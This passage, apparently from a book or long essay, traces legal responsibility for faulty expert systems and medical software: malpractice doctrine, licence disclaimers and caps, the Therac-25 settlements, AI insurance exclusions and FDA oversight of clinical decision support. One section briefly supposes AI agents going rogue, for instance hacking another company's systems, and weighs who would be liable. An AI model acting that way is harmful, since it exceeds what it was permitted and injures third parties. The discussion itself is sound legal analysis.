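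Mortimer thought that physicians might one day be liable for not relying on an expert system, because such systems could become more reliable than human judgement. She gave the example of INTERNIST, which doctors could use as a checklist to make sure they had not overlooked a possible diagnosis. In the South African doctoral thesis *Issues of Civil Liability Arising from the Use of Expert Systems*, Alheit (1997) treated non-use as a source of harm alongside defective programs and incorrect use.

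The comparison with radios has limits, because receivers were cheap and nobody doubted that they worked, while MYCIN's best evidence came from ten cases. Courts also usually let doctors define the standard of care, so the patient would need physicians to testify that a careful colleague would have used the program. Few would say so before the program was in common use, and some doctors might put off using it for fear of being sued.

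A physician is not automatically liable for following or overruling the program's advice. A court asks whether the decision was reasonable when the physician made it, not whether the program turned out to be right. But if the physician overrules good advice, the patient's lawyer may have a written record of that advice to use as evidence.

Hand's principle can also count against developers who only follow industry practice. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American decisions on technology and found that complying with a technical standard almost never settles a case. Breaking a standard is rarely enough on its own to prove liability either.

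### What lawyers and programmers expected

The lawyers differed mainly over who should bear the loss. Gemignani argued that if society needs a technology that nobody fully understands or controls, all its users should share the risk. Frank left most of the loss with the physician. Marshal Willick's 1986 article in the *Rutgers Computer and Technology Law Journal* linked malpractice with the unauthorised practice of a profession, a counterpart to Frank's point about licensing.

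Cole expected everyone to be at risk and urged companies to plan for lawsuits early, because a small initial expense would save much more later. His *Tort Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Cole, 1990) covers the subject in more than a hundred pages. Mykytyn, Mykytyn and Slinkman (1990), in *Expert Systems*, similarly warned managers that knowledge engineers, specialists and users could all face legal scrutiny, and that courts might come to see expert systems as bodies of knowledge and experience instead of "passive computer software".

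Cole's and Mykytyn's view is safer to rely on for predicting who gets sued, though Frank's may better predict who would have lost in the 1980s. Frank was optimistic for developers because he expected professionals to use the programs on the public's behalf. He doubted that AI programs would soon reach consumers directly, because they were expensive and experts would resist giving up control. Developers have since lost much of the protection those professionals provided, because chatbots now give medical advice to anyone.

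RISKS Forum readers argued over the same issues in December 1987. Jerry Leichter had complained that the question of suing over an expert system's advice was not even interesting, and that asking it showed misplaced trust in computers. William Brown replied with the example of an expert system for hospital emergency rooms that gave the night-shift physician the knowledge of twenty specialists. The physician would have no time to second-guess it, and sooner or later incomplete advice would kill someone. But if the hospital refused to buy the system, other patients might die for lack of a quick decision. Brown's example is a good answer to Frank, because a physician who cannot realistically check the advice adds little independent judgement.

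William Swan described a more ordinary failure. He followed the help screen on a new photocopier through several repairs, then reached an instruction to remove paper from the "duplexor", with no explanation of what or where that was. He thought a printed manual with no entry for the part would have been obviously incomplete, but the helpful screen hid the gap. The antibiotic program has the same problem, because a physician who has answered ten sensible questions may assume that the program has covered everything important.

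Programmers also feared being held liable themselves. George Bray reported, partly from memory, that families of the Therac-25's victims had sued everyone responsible, including the engineer who wrote the editing feature. He thought the bug would have been very hard to find and asked whether programmers were liable for what their software did.

### The missing test case

No reported decision seems to have settled these questions while expert systems were being promoted as the next important kind of software. Frank wrote in 1988 that no court had yet decided in a tort case whether software was a product or a service. A year later Mortimer found no case or standard for applying professional liability to a program.

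The closest cases Cole could cite involved ordinary data processing and financial loss. In *Independent School District No. 454 v. Statistical Tabulating Corporation* (1973), a firm's miscalculation had left a school underinsured when it burned down. A federal court let the district sue the firm for negligence even though the two had no contract. In *Black, Jackson and Simmons Insurance Brokerage v. IBM* (1982), an Illinois court rejected a claim under Section 552 because IBM had sold equipment and programs for processing information. A vendor of antibiotic advice is arguably closer to the tabulating firm, since its customers pay for answers. But neither case involved a physical injury or a professional who could have rejected the result.

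Hyman, Johnston and Spar, in *Knowledge Based and Expert Systems*, had called lawsuits over defective expert systems inevitable. But liability was still unsettled in September 1992, when a reader of an internet discussion group asked whether the specialist, the knowledge engineer or the controller would be responsible for a crash caused by an air-traffic program. One of the replies was Schuette (1992), *Legality of Expert Systems*. Cases were scarce, probably in part because few hospitals used these programs and it was easier to sue the doctor.

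### Fault-based claims in Europe

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

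The proposal would have done little for the allergy patient. Its preamble excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice that a person then took into account, because a court could trace the harm to that person's decision. Frank's argument about superseding judgement is similar. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, so it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, and did so later that year.

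In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Unlike an ordinary search user, a physician has a professional duty to check, so the ruling would not necessarily defeat the vendor's defence in the allergy case. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Wagner, 2026) argues that calling a tool "advisory" does not change the basic analysis in American law, where courts still ask about duty, breach, foreseeability and causation.

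### Agents and the American bills

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice, change the balance between these elements. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, there may be no human intermediary, like the physician, whose judgement could break the chain of causation. But Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that AI systems can act in ways their developers neither programmed nor fully foresaw, which makes it harder to say what a careful developer should have prevented. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for such claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Under negligence, victims bear any loss that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care.

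This has become a practical issue in Washington. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, while experts warn that existing law may not cover rogue agents. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
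- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The broadest proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is not yet law, and most of its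 measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

A statutory duty of care would settle only the first step of a negligence claim, and the victim would still have to prove that the company had been careless. Liability for unintended actions could go much further if it applied even to a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. But it might not help the allergy patient, because the program only made a recommendation and the vendor could argue that giving her the penicillin was the physician's action.

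## How contracts, settlements and insurance shifted the loss

Faulty business software usually causes financial loss rather than injury, and for purely financial losses American courts look first to the contract between buyer and seller, which the seller has normally written. Nissenbaum complained that software licences gave companies ownership without liability. The licences did this mainly through a few standard clauses.

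### A $5,000 program and a $2 million mistake

Suppose a builder buys a $5,000 program to add up its bids. The builder means to bid $20 million for a hospital that will cost $19 million to build, but the program leaves out a subcontractor's price, so the builder bids $18 million. It wins the job and loses $1 million instead of earning $1 million.

Without special terms, sales law is generous to the builder. The program was unfit for its ordinary purpose, so the seller broke an implied warranty. The builder can claim the difference between the program's value as promised and as delivered, say $4,000. It can also claim consequential losses, which are further losses that the seller had reason to expect, in this case up to $2 million. (That figure assumes the builder would also have won at $20 million. If a rival had bid $19.5 million, the builder would have earned nothing, so the mistake cost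 it only $1 million.)

Levy and Bell, who wrote for software companies, offered sample clauses to prevent such claims. The table shows what each would do by itself.

| Term in the licence | Effect | Most the builder could recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary sales law applies | $2,004,000 |
| Disclaimer of implied warranties | The builder must find an express promise that the seller broke | Nothing, if there was no such promise |
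| Exclusion of consequential losses | Removes the loss on the bid | $4,000 |
| Cap at the purchase price | Limits the total | $5,000 |

Sellers combined these clauses because any of them could fail. For example, a licence might limit the buyer to repair or replacement, but the seller might be unable to provide a working program. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), a federal appeals court found the seller's failure so complete that it also refused to enforce the exclusion of consequential losses. Levy and Bell therefore advised sellers to put the exclusion in a separate clause. They also recommended an integration clause, which makes the written contract the whole agreement, so that the buyer could not rely on a salesperson's promises.

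If the builder sued for negligence instead, it would face the economic loss rule, under which people generally recover purely financial losses through contract claims, not tort claims. The rule exists because buyer and seller could have bargained over the risk, and because a cap on damages would be useless if the buyer could avoid it by calling the same loss negligence. In *Office Supply v. Basic/Four* (1982), a company claimed $186,000 for lost customers, income and staff time after its computer system failed. The court enforced a clause limiting the company to repair or replacement, and Levy and Bell cite the same case for the rule that a contract bars a negligence claim over economic loss. Fraud was the main exception, since a seller that lied about its program could owe damages even if the losses were purely financial.

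There is a reasonable case for the cap. If one customer in 1,000 suffered a $2 million loss, a seller that covered those losses would have to add about $2,000 to the price of each copy. Customers who bid on garages would then be insuring customers who bid on hospitals. The builder also knows the size of its bids and can check each total before submitting it. The argument is much weaker if the seller knows about a fault and the buyer does not.

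### Terms inside the box

These clauses protect the seller only if they are part of the contract. Packaged software came with a shrinkwrap licence, named after the plastic around the box, and buyers often could not read it until they had paid. Louisiana passed a law to make such licences enforceable. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that federal copyright law overrode the Louisiana law, according to a summary from Harvard University.

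In *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* (1991), the Third Circuit ruled against the software maker. Step-Saver assembled computer systems for law and medical offices. It ordered copies of an operating program by telephone, typically twenty at a time, and the maker promised to ship them. Neither side mentioned warranties during the calls, but the licence on each box disclaimed nearly all of them and treated opening the package as acceptance. The systems had problems, at least twelve customers sued Step-Saver, and Step-Saver sued the maker.

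Under older contract law, the party that sent the last form usually won, because the other side accepted that form's terms by going ahead with the deal. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model sales law that American states have adopted, had replaced that rule. The Third Circuit treated the licence as another form, which arrived after the deal was made and would have changed it substantially. The disclaimer did not apply because Step-Saver had never expressly agreed to it.

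Five years later, the Seventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996). Zeidenberg had bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM in a shop and offered its data online for a fee, which the licence in the box prohibited. The court reasoned that a seller may offer a contract that the buyer accepts by using the software after having a chance to read the terms. The box mentioned the licence, and a buyer who disliked it could return the program for a refund. Although the dispute was about copying rather than a defect, the same reasoning could make a warranty disclaimer part of the contract. In 1997 the court extended that reasoning to a computer ordered by telephone.

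The two courts disagreed about when the contract was formed. The licence was a late addition if the contract was formed on the telephone, but part of the offer if the contract was formed when the buyer opened the box or started the program.

### Mortenson's bid

The Supreme Court of Washington applied the newer view in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), which involved a loss almost identical to the builder's. Mortenson, a national construction contractor, ordered eight copies of Timberline's bidding program in July 1993. That December it used the program to bid for work at a Seattle hospital. On the day it prepared the bid, the program stopped 19 times with the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate", but Mortenson submitted the bid anyway. It won the job and then learned that its bid was about $1.95 million lower than intended.

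The licence appeared on the disk pouches and inside the manuals, and it limited Timberline's liability to the licence fee. Mortenson said it had never seen these terms. The trial judge remarked that the ruling might have been different in 1985 but enforced the cap. The state's highest court agreed, holding that Mortenson had accepted the licence by using the program, whether or not anyone there had read it. The court distinguished *Step-Saver* because Mortenson was the program's user, not a reseller, and had used Timberline's licensed software for years. Justice Sanders dissented because, in his view, Mortenson had made the offer with its purchase order and Timberline's dealer had accepted by signing it, before anyone opened a box.

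Mortenson also argued that the cap was unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. An internal Timberline memo from May 1993, nearly seven weeks before the order, described a bug that appeared under four unusual conditions and concluded that it was not a major problem. Some other customers had apparently received a corrected version. Timberline's lead programmer later acknowledged that those four conditions could reproduce Mortenson's error message. In ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In*, Mortenson's lawyer called Timberline's knowledge of the defect the most shocking thing about the case.

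The court answered that hidden defects do not make a cap unconscionable, because such clauses divide "unknown or undeterminable risks". That reasoning fits a bug nobody has found much better than this one, which Timberline knew about and Mortenson did not. It also leaves sellers with little financial reason to warn customers about known faults. But Mortenson had 19 warnings of its own and was hardly a helpless consumer. Because the court ruled on the licence without a trial, nobody established whether the bug had caused the low bid.

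### Two laws from 1999

The software industry also wanted legislation that would settle the question everywhere. The American Law Institute and the national conference of state commissioners that writes model laws began drafting it together as a new article of the UCC. The Institute withdrew in 1999, and the commissioners approved the draft that July as a separate model law, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). It made mass-market licences enforceable if the buyer showed agreement, for instance by clicking a button. A buyer who could see the terms only after paying had a right to return the program. Sellers could disclaim implied warranties and exclude consequential losses, much as under the UCC.

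Consumer groups, librarians, many state attorneys general, and professional societies such as the ACM opposed UCITA. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it, and a few states passed laws to protect their residents from it. The commissioners stopped promoting it in 2003. By then it mattered less to sellers, because decisions like *ProCD* and *Mortenson* had already given them much of what they wanted.

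Congress acted faster on the year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900, and companies feared many lawsuits. The Y2K Act, which became law in July 1999, covered such failures if they occurred before 2003, but it did not cover claims for personal injury or wrongful death. A plaintiff had to give notice and wait 30 days for a response, plus another 60 if the defendant offered to fix the problem. Courts had to enforce written disclaimers and liability caps in most cases. The Act also wrote a version of the economic loss rule into federal law, and in most cases it made each defendant pay only its own share of the damages.

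### Why a licence seldom stops an injured patient

Disclaimers and caps seldom bar claims for bodily injury. Levy and Bell explain that, under the UCC, courts presume a clause is unconscionable if it excludes consequential damages for personal injury caused by consumer goods, but make no such presumption for commercial losses. The economic loss rule does not apply either, because bodily injury is not a purely financial loss. For most medical programs, the simpler reason is that the patient never agreed to the licence.

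The patient who received penicillin despite her allergy could therefore sue the vendor regardless of its contract with the hospital. The contract would matter if the hospital paid her $3 million and then tried to recover the money from the vendor for breach of warranty. The hospital's loss would be financial, and the vendor could invoke a clause capping its liability at the purchase price. Levy and Bell also suggested that medical software contracts require buyers to let only certain licensed professionals operate the program. A hospital that broke this promise would have a weaker claim against the vendor.

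### What the Therac-25 settlements bought

The Therac-25 suits involved bodily injury and a physical machine, so AECL could not have relied much on a licence. The Marietta patient sued AECL and the hospital in autumn 1985. According to a timeline on Computing Cases, a computing ethics website, the family of the first Tyler patient sued in September 1986, about a month after his death. Survivors of the second Yakima patient also sued, alleging that the overdose had shortened his life and caused needless suffering.

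The Marietta patient's lawyer, Bill Bird, told *Saturday Night* that AECL had given him little information in reply to written questions. He then gave notice that he would question its staff under oath, and "at that point they settled". Leveson and Turner report that in one of the Therac-25 suits, AECL employees could not describe the programmer's education or experience. Lawyers tried to question the programmer directly, but the parties settled first. The Yakima suit over the 1987 accident also ended in a settlement.

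Settling made sense for both sides. The Marietta patient got compensation without having to prove which fault had burned her, and AECL avoided a verdict and further questioning. But the settlement set no precedent and, at first, left the public without an explanation. A court might have ruled on whether leaving out the interlocks made the machine defective, and the makers of other computer-controlled devices would have had to take notice of such a ruling.

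The suits did reveal some facts. In a case arising from the Tyler accidents, AECL's quality control manager testified that two clinics, one of them Marietta, had found a problem with the cursor-up key in the machine's service mode in early 1985. The problem recurred that summer, and both times AECL thought it had fixed the software. Leveson and Turner could not tell whether it was related to the Tyler bug. Their account, which drew on such testimony, appeared in 1993, six years after the last overdose. AECL alleged errors in the account, but when Saturday Night asked about them, a spokesman replied, "We regret that this occurred and don't want to rehash it."

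Fear of lawsuits also made people more guarded while the machines were still in use. Tim Still, the Marietta physicist, said AECL telephoned him after he told colleagues about the first injury and warned him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. Some physicists brought lawyers to a meeting with AECL in March 1987.

Insurance also affects settlements. Claims Journal (2013) reports that the family of a lung cancer patient in Hawaii settled for $15 million after a programming error allegedly gave him about 2.5 times the proper dose of radiation. Two of his doctors were to pay $1 million each, the limit of their insurance policies, so their payments are a poor measure of their share of the blame.

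### Karnow's registry

In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, Karnow (1996), a San Francisco lawyer, proposed paying victims without first finding a responsible person. He expected that expert systems would give way to "intelligent agents" that acted without instructions and worked with other programs across many computers. If such a group of programs caused an accident, he thought a court could not sensibly pick out one programmer, operator or piece of code as the legal cause. He proposed a body called the Turing Registry, which would certify programs and compensate people for damage those programs caused.

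His example was an agent that learns its owner's travel habits and books flights and hotels. Its developer submits it to the registry, whose examiners ask how much it can decide alone, whether it might stray outside the travel business and how well it responds to remote commands. More capable and independent programs pay higher premiums. The registry then adds an encrypted certificate, and airlines and hotels admit only certified programs. If the agent blocks out five floors of a hotel at Christmas, the registry pays the hotel. The registry has to establish only that a certified program was involved, not whether anyone was careless or whose contribution mattered most.

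Ordinary liability insurance normally pays when the policyholder is legally liable to someone. Other policies cover the holder's own losses but exclude some causes, so insurers and customers still argue over what caused the damage.

Karnow admitted that people could still sue over what the registry covered, and that the registry might not help outsiders, such as a neighbourhood that lost power because of a program's decision. He also acknowledged that programs that rewrote themselves would be hard to recognise, so he proposed attaching the certificate to every message they sent. He left open whether examiners could estimate a program's danger at all. He allowed the registry to limit payments per program, site or event, much like Timberline's cap.

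His link between intelligence and risk is doubtful too. The antibiotic program that never checks for allergies is simple, narrow and easy to switch off, so it might get a low premium. Once certified programs were everywhere, almost any computer accident would involve one, so the registry could end up paying for damage that its programs had only passed along.

The hardest problem is probably that copies of a program fail together. Suppose the registry certifies 10,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $200,000 in damage. If they fail independently, the registry can expect about ten accidents and $2 million in claims a year, which a premium of $200 per agent would cover. If instead all 10,000 share one flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of making every copy fail, the average annual loss is still $2 million, but the registry would owe $2 billion at once in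 a year when the flaw caused that failure.

### AI insurance and its exclusions

Nobody built Karnow's registry, though a few insurance products now resemble parts of it. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover for AI tools that perform worse than expected, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It assesses each tool before insuring it. The American start-up AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Customers buy these policies by choice, whereas Karnow's proposal depended on airlines and hotels turning away any program without a certificate.

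Much of the market is moving in the other direction. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers used to cover AI risks without mentioning them, for instance under policies for software errors or data breaches, but now address AI expressly, more often to exclude it than to include it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced an exclusion that insurers can add to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by outsiders. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms arising from generative AI. Jones Day (2026) expects widespread adoption and notes that the insurer Berkley has an AI exclusion labelled "absolute", although some losses may still fall under cyber or property policies. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)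 quoted a lawyer who saw more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms.

The form defines generative AI as systems "trained on data" that can create content or responses, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. MYCIN would probably fall outside this definition because people wrote its rules by hand, but a chatbot that gave the same antibiotic advice would meet it. Unlike a valid disclaimer, which can cancel a buyer's claim, an exclusion does not cancel the injured patient's claim. The business still owes the damages, but if it has no other cover and too little money, the patient may win in court and collect almost nothing.

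## How the FDA exempted software that a clinician could overrule

Device regulation is meant to prevent injuries by making manufacturers satisfy the government about a product before they sell it, whereas lawsuits, contracts and insurance determine who pays after an injury. The FDA regulates devices in the United States, but since 1987 it has mostly exempted programs whose advice a doctor can check and reject. The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors will usually catch a program's mistakes if they are able to.

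### A contrivance with a doctor in front of it

Congress gave the FDA most of its powers over medical devices in 1976, when few devices contained software. But the legal definition of a device was broad enough to cover programs, because it included any instrument, machine or "contrivance" intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. According to the FDA's (1996) summary of a public workshop, an official named Harvey Rudolph explained that much software was a component or accessory of a device, and that the rest probably counted as a contrivance.

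A seller's claims about a product also affect whether it counts as a medical device. Horn (1991), in *FDA-HIMA Conference on Regulation of Software*, gives the example of a computer manufacturer whose advertisement claimed that a hospital could deliver superior care because it used the company's mainframes. In theory, the claim made the mainframes medical devices that needed FDA clearance. In practice, Horn writes, the FDA telephones such a company and tells it to stop running the advertisement.

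Device makers had to register with the FDA, follow its manufacturing rules and usually submit their products for review before sale. Rudolph said applying these requirements rigorously to every medical program would be a tremendous burden on the agency and medicine. The FDA therefore needed a way to decide which programs to exempt.

It proposed one in a draft policy in 1987. According to Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the draft exempted four groups of computer products from registration and from notifying the FDA before sale:

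- general-purpose products
- products that licensed practitioners made for their own practices
- products for teaching and non-clinical research
- products that gave an opportunity for "competent human intervention"

Manufacturers had to notify the FDA about a product that excluded competent human intervention, or that was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Anything else needed full approval, a much more demanding process. A second draft in 1989 kept the same scheme.

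The fourth group covered most expert systems. "Competent human intervention" meant that a qualified person could use clinical judgement to check the program's output before it affected a patient. Three programs described earlier show how this test applied.

| Program | Who could catch a mistake in time | Likely status under the 1989 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital program that recommends antibiotics | The physician, who decides what to prescribe | Exempt |
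| Mortimer's home diagnosis program | Only a family with no medical training | Probably not exempt |
| Therac-25 control software | Nobody, once the beam was on | Regulated as part of the machine |

The test was easy to apply because an official only had to know whether a clinician could overrule the program. But this meant that it treated good and bad programs alike. The antibiotic program that took no account of allergies would have been exempt because a physician could have read the patient's chart. Frank argued that the physician's judgement also protected the vendor from a negligence claim. If he was right, the involvement of one physician, however busy, could free the vendor from both regulation and liability for negligence.

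People can also have an "opportunity" to intervene without knowing that they should. The Therac-25's operators could have stopped before they turned on the beam, but the screen gave them no reason to. A person can check a computer's answer only with information from another source, or with enough knowledge to see that the answer is wrong.

### The attempt to replace the test

The FDA followed the draft for years but never finalized it. In January 1996, Rudolph told the workshop that the agency strictly speaking had no software policy and was now writing one.

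Officials had come to think that automation was undermining the old test. In Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation*, Chuck Furfine of the FDA's science office gave the example of a machine that administers drugs automatically when a patient's condition changes. This is a poor example, because such a machine leaves no opportunity for a clinician to intervene and so would never have been exempt. Programs that still involved a doctor but automated more of the reasoning were a harder problem.

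The FDA was already treating some of those programs more strictly than the draft implied. Its reviewers were less concerned about software that interpreted electrocardiograms, the electrical traces of a heartbeat, if a suitable physician reread every trace. But general clinicians also used this software, so the reviewers routinely asked for accuracy figures for each interpretation it could give. In 1995 the FDA approved its first two computerised readers of cervical smears, but only for rechecking slides that a person had already judged normal. This reversed the arrangement in the draft policy, in which a person checked the computer's work.

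Rudolph proposed replacing the single test with six criteria: how serious the disease was, how soon someone had to act on the information, whether the advice agreed with accepted practice, how the program presented its data, whether it gave advice about an individual patient, and how clear its algorithm was. MYCIN would have had a mixed result. It advised on individual patients with meningitis, which can kill within days, but its rules came from recognised specialists and a doctor could read them. The criteria reflect what makes a program dangerous better than the old test did, but they leave much more room for officials to disagree.

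Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA to hold medical software hearing* (1996) announced that the FDA and the National Library of Medicine had called a meeting for 3 and 4 September 1996. The industry, which had revenues of about $12.5 billion the year before, was already worried when it arrived. Its objections went well beyond expert systems because the FDA had not said how far its regulation would extend. One trade association's vice president asked whether the FDA wanted to regulate satellites and modems.

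Hospital records were the main concern. In *FDA considers a move to regulate hospital patient information software* (1997), Linda Kloss of the American Health Information Management Association pointed out that a vendor would need new approval after every major modification, when nobody yet knew what a good electronic record should look like. Carla Smith, who ran a trade group for health-software companies, added that hospitals connected so many programs that it was often impossible to say where the clinical part ended.

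Both sides had the example of blood banks in mind. In the 1980s, some blood banks had accidentally released tainted blood, partly because of software errors, and the FDA began to regulate the programs that tracked donations. Horn reported in 1991 that about a third of the vendors had closed. By 1997, Ed Larsen, a consultant to Smith's group, put the share at more than half, according to *FDA weighs policing electronic patient record* (1997). He took this as proof that regulation had halted the industry. The closures may equally mean that many vendors had been selling programs they could not show to be safe.

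Randolph Miller, who had worked on INTERNIST-1, argued that the FDA was solving a problem that did not exist. He knew of no significant incident in which medical software had hurt patients, and said there was plenty of evidence that computers had prevented harm. The Therac-25 is an exception, so he presumably meant records and advisory programs. Even for these, the absence of known incidents proves little, because when a doctor follows bad advice, the hospital is likely to record a wrong diagnosis rather than a software failure. MD+DI's *Advancing Technologies Put Device Software on the Fast Track* reported that, according to the FDA, software in places such as blood banks and clinical laboratories had been involved in many incidents that nobody was required to report.

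Not everyone in the industry wanted advisory programs exempted. Harv Mayerowicz, whose company sold software for planning patients' care, thought the FDA probably should regulate a program that told users what care to provide based on its own internal intelligence, a standard that would have covered MYCIN. He wanted the exemption for programs that only stored or monitored information.

### The consortium's alternative

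*Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems* (Miller and Gardner, 1997) gave the fullest reply to the FDA, on behalf of a group of organisations in medical informatics, health records, libraries and nursing. It proposed four levels of risk for clinical software, each with a matching level of oversight. The FDA would exempt most programs and concentrate on those with the highest risk and little opportunity for competent human intervention. Hospitals would supervise the rest through local committees, much as they already supervised research on patients, and developers would adopt a code of good business practice.

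There were good reasons to prefer local supervision. Hospitals seldom use a program exactly as the vendor supplies it. They connect it to their own laboratory and pharmacy systems, change the settings and train their own staff, and any of these steps can introduce a mistake that a reviewer in Washington would never see. A local committee could also act within days. Miller and Gardner added that the FDA lacked the budget to review so many systems well, and a superficial review might have reassured doctors without protecting anyone.

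The Therac-25 accidents are the best argument against relying on local committees. A committee at Tyler would not have known about the injury at Marietta and would have had no power over the manufacturer, AECL. If 200 hospitals use the same antibiotic program and it harms one patient a year in each, each committee may conclude that it has seen an unlucky case. Local supervision works for faults in how a hospital installs a program, but someone has to collect reports from all the hospitals to find a fault that every copy shares.

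The FDA never finished its own proposal, so the consortium did not have to win the argument outright. In May 1997 senior staff had Rudolph's draft, and he hoped to announce something within months, but no new policy followed. The agency withdrew the 1989 draft in January 2005, and the FDA (2011) later explained that medical software had become too varied for a single policy to cover.

### Binding rules for software inside machines

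The industry won no such freedom for software that ran medical devices. A detailed rule on reporting injuries, which covered hospitals as well as manufacturers, took effect on 31 July 1996, according to *FDA offers workshops, video on device reporting* (1996). The bigger change was the Quality System Regulation, in force from 1997. The FDA had only recommended in 1989 that manufacturers plan for quality before production, but the new regulation required them to control the design process and validate their software.

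To validate software, a manufacturer must show with objective evidence that the software meets users' needs and serves its intended purpose, under real or simulated conditions. The hours of use that AECL had counted as testing would hardly have met this standard.

FDA inspectors had begun looking at software several years earlier. Horn described a drug factory that received violation notices over an ordinary office computer. The factory used it for statistics in a project to improve production, not to control manufacture or judge quality. Among other things, the inspectors objected that the factory did not back up the computer regularly and had not properly validated the program. Even a spreadsheet could be inspected if a factory used it to calculate a measure of quality, while an expert system that told a doctor which drugs to prescribe could be exempt.

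For programs that did need review, the FDA based its level of scrutiny on how badly a failure could hurt someone. Horn's example of low risk was a machine that measured urine flow with a funnel, a flask and a scale, because doctors would take many other measurements before deciding anything. His example of high risk was the device that programs a pacemaker. FDA (1996) admitted in a December notice that its method of grading risk had confused both manufacturers and its own reviewers.

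FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (1998) revised the method and called for a hazard analysis. Risk estimates normally multiply the severity of an accident by its probability, but a design fault does not occur at random, as the failure of a worn switch does. The FDA therefore advised manufacturers to assume that a software failure will occur and to judge the hazard by its severity alone. This would have ruled out the tiny probabilities that were the central error in AECL's safety figures. The guidance was only advice, but it gave manufacturers the clearest account of how to satisfy a binding regulation.

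There is some support for crediting the Therac-25 with all these rules. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) names it as typical of the cases that traditionally worried regulators. In 1986 and 1987, the FDA also demanded documentation, a test plan and new tests after every change from its manufacturer, AECL, and these demands look like an early version of the later regulation.

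GAO's *Software Used in Medical Devices Needs Better Controls* (1981) warned the head of the FDA about patient safety almost four years before the first Therac-25 overdose. To justify the Quality System Regulation, the FDA cited a study of software-related recalls from 1983 to 1991, according to Mintz's *Coverage of FDA’s AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021). The study traced over 90% of the failures to design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before production. The Therac-25 was the best-known case from those years, so it probably helped justify the regulation, but the FDA based its official argument on the pattern across many devices.

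It is hard to tell from recalls whether the rules made devices safer. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (2011), software caused 6% of device recalls between 1983 and 1997 and 11.3% between 1999 and 2005. Far more devices contained software by the later period, so the share could have risen even if each program had become more reliable.

### The test returns in the Cures Act

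Congress revived the idea behind competent human intervention in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. By then the usual name for such programs was clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. The Act says that such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as a heart monitor.
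- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It is meant to let that professional "independently review" the basis for the recommendations, and not rely primarily on them.

The last condition goes further than the 1987 draft, which required only that a doctor could overrule the program. Under the Act, the doctor must also be able to see why the program made its recommendation. The Act also has more legal force, since the FDA cannot withdraw it as it withdrew the draft. Some of the exclusions may have changed little in practice. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) notes that the FDA arguably never had authority over certain kinds of software, partly because the U.S. Constitution protects speech.

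At first, the FDA read the Act narrowly. Its 2022 guidance treated a program as a device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, or supported urgent decisions. Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) objected that some of these limits were not in the statute.

The FDA relaxed several of its restrictions on clinical decision support software in January 2026, without first asking for public comment. Under its revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that gives a single recommendation is still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that this lets the agency reverse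 the policy later without reinterpreting the law. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA did not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

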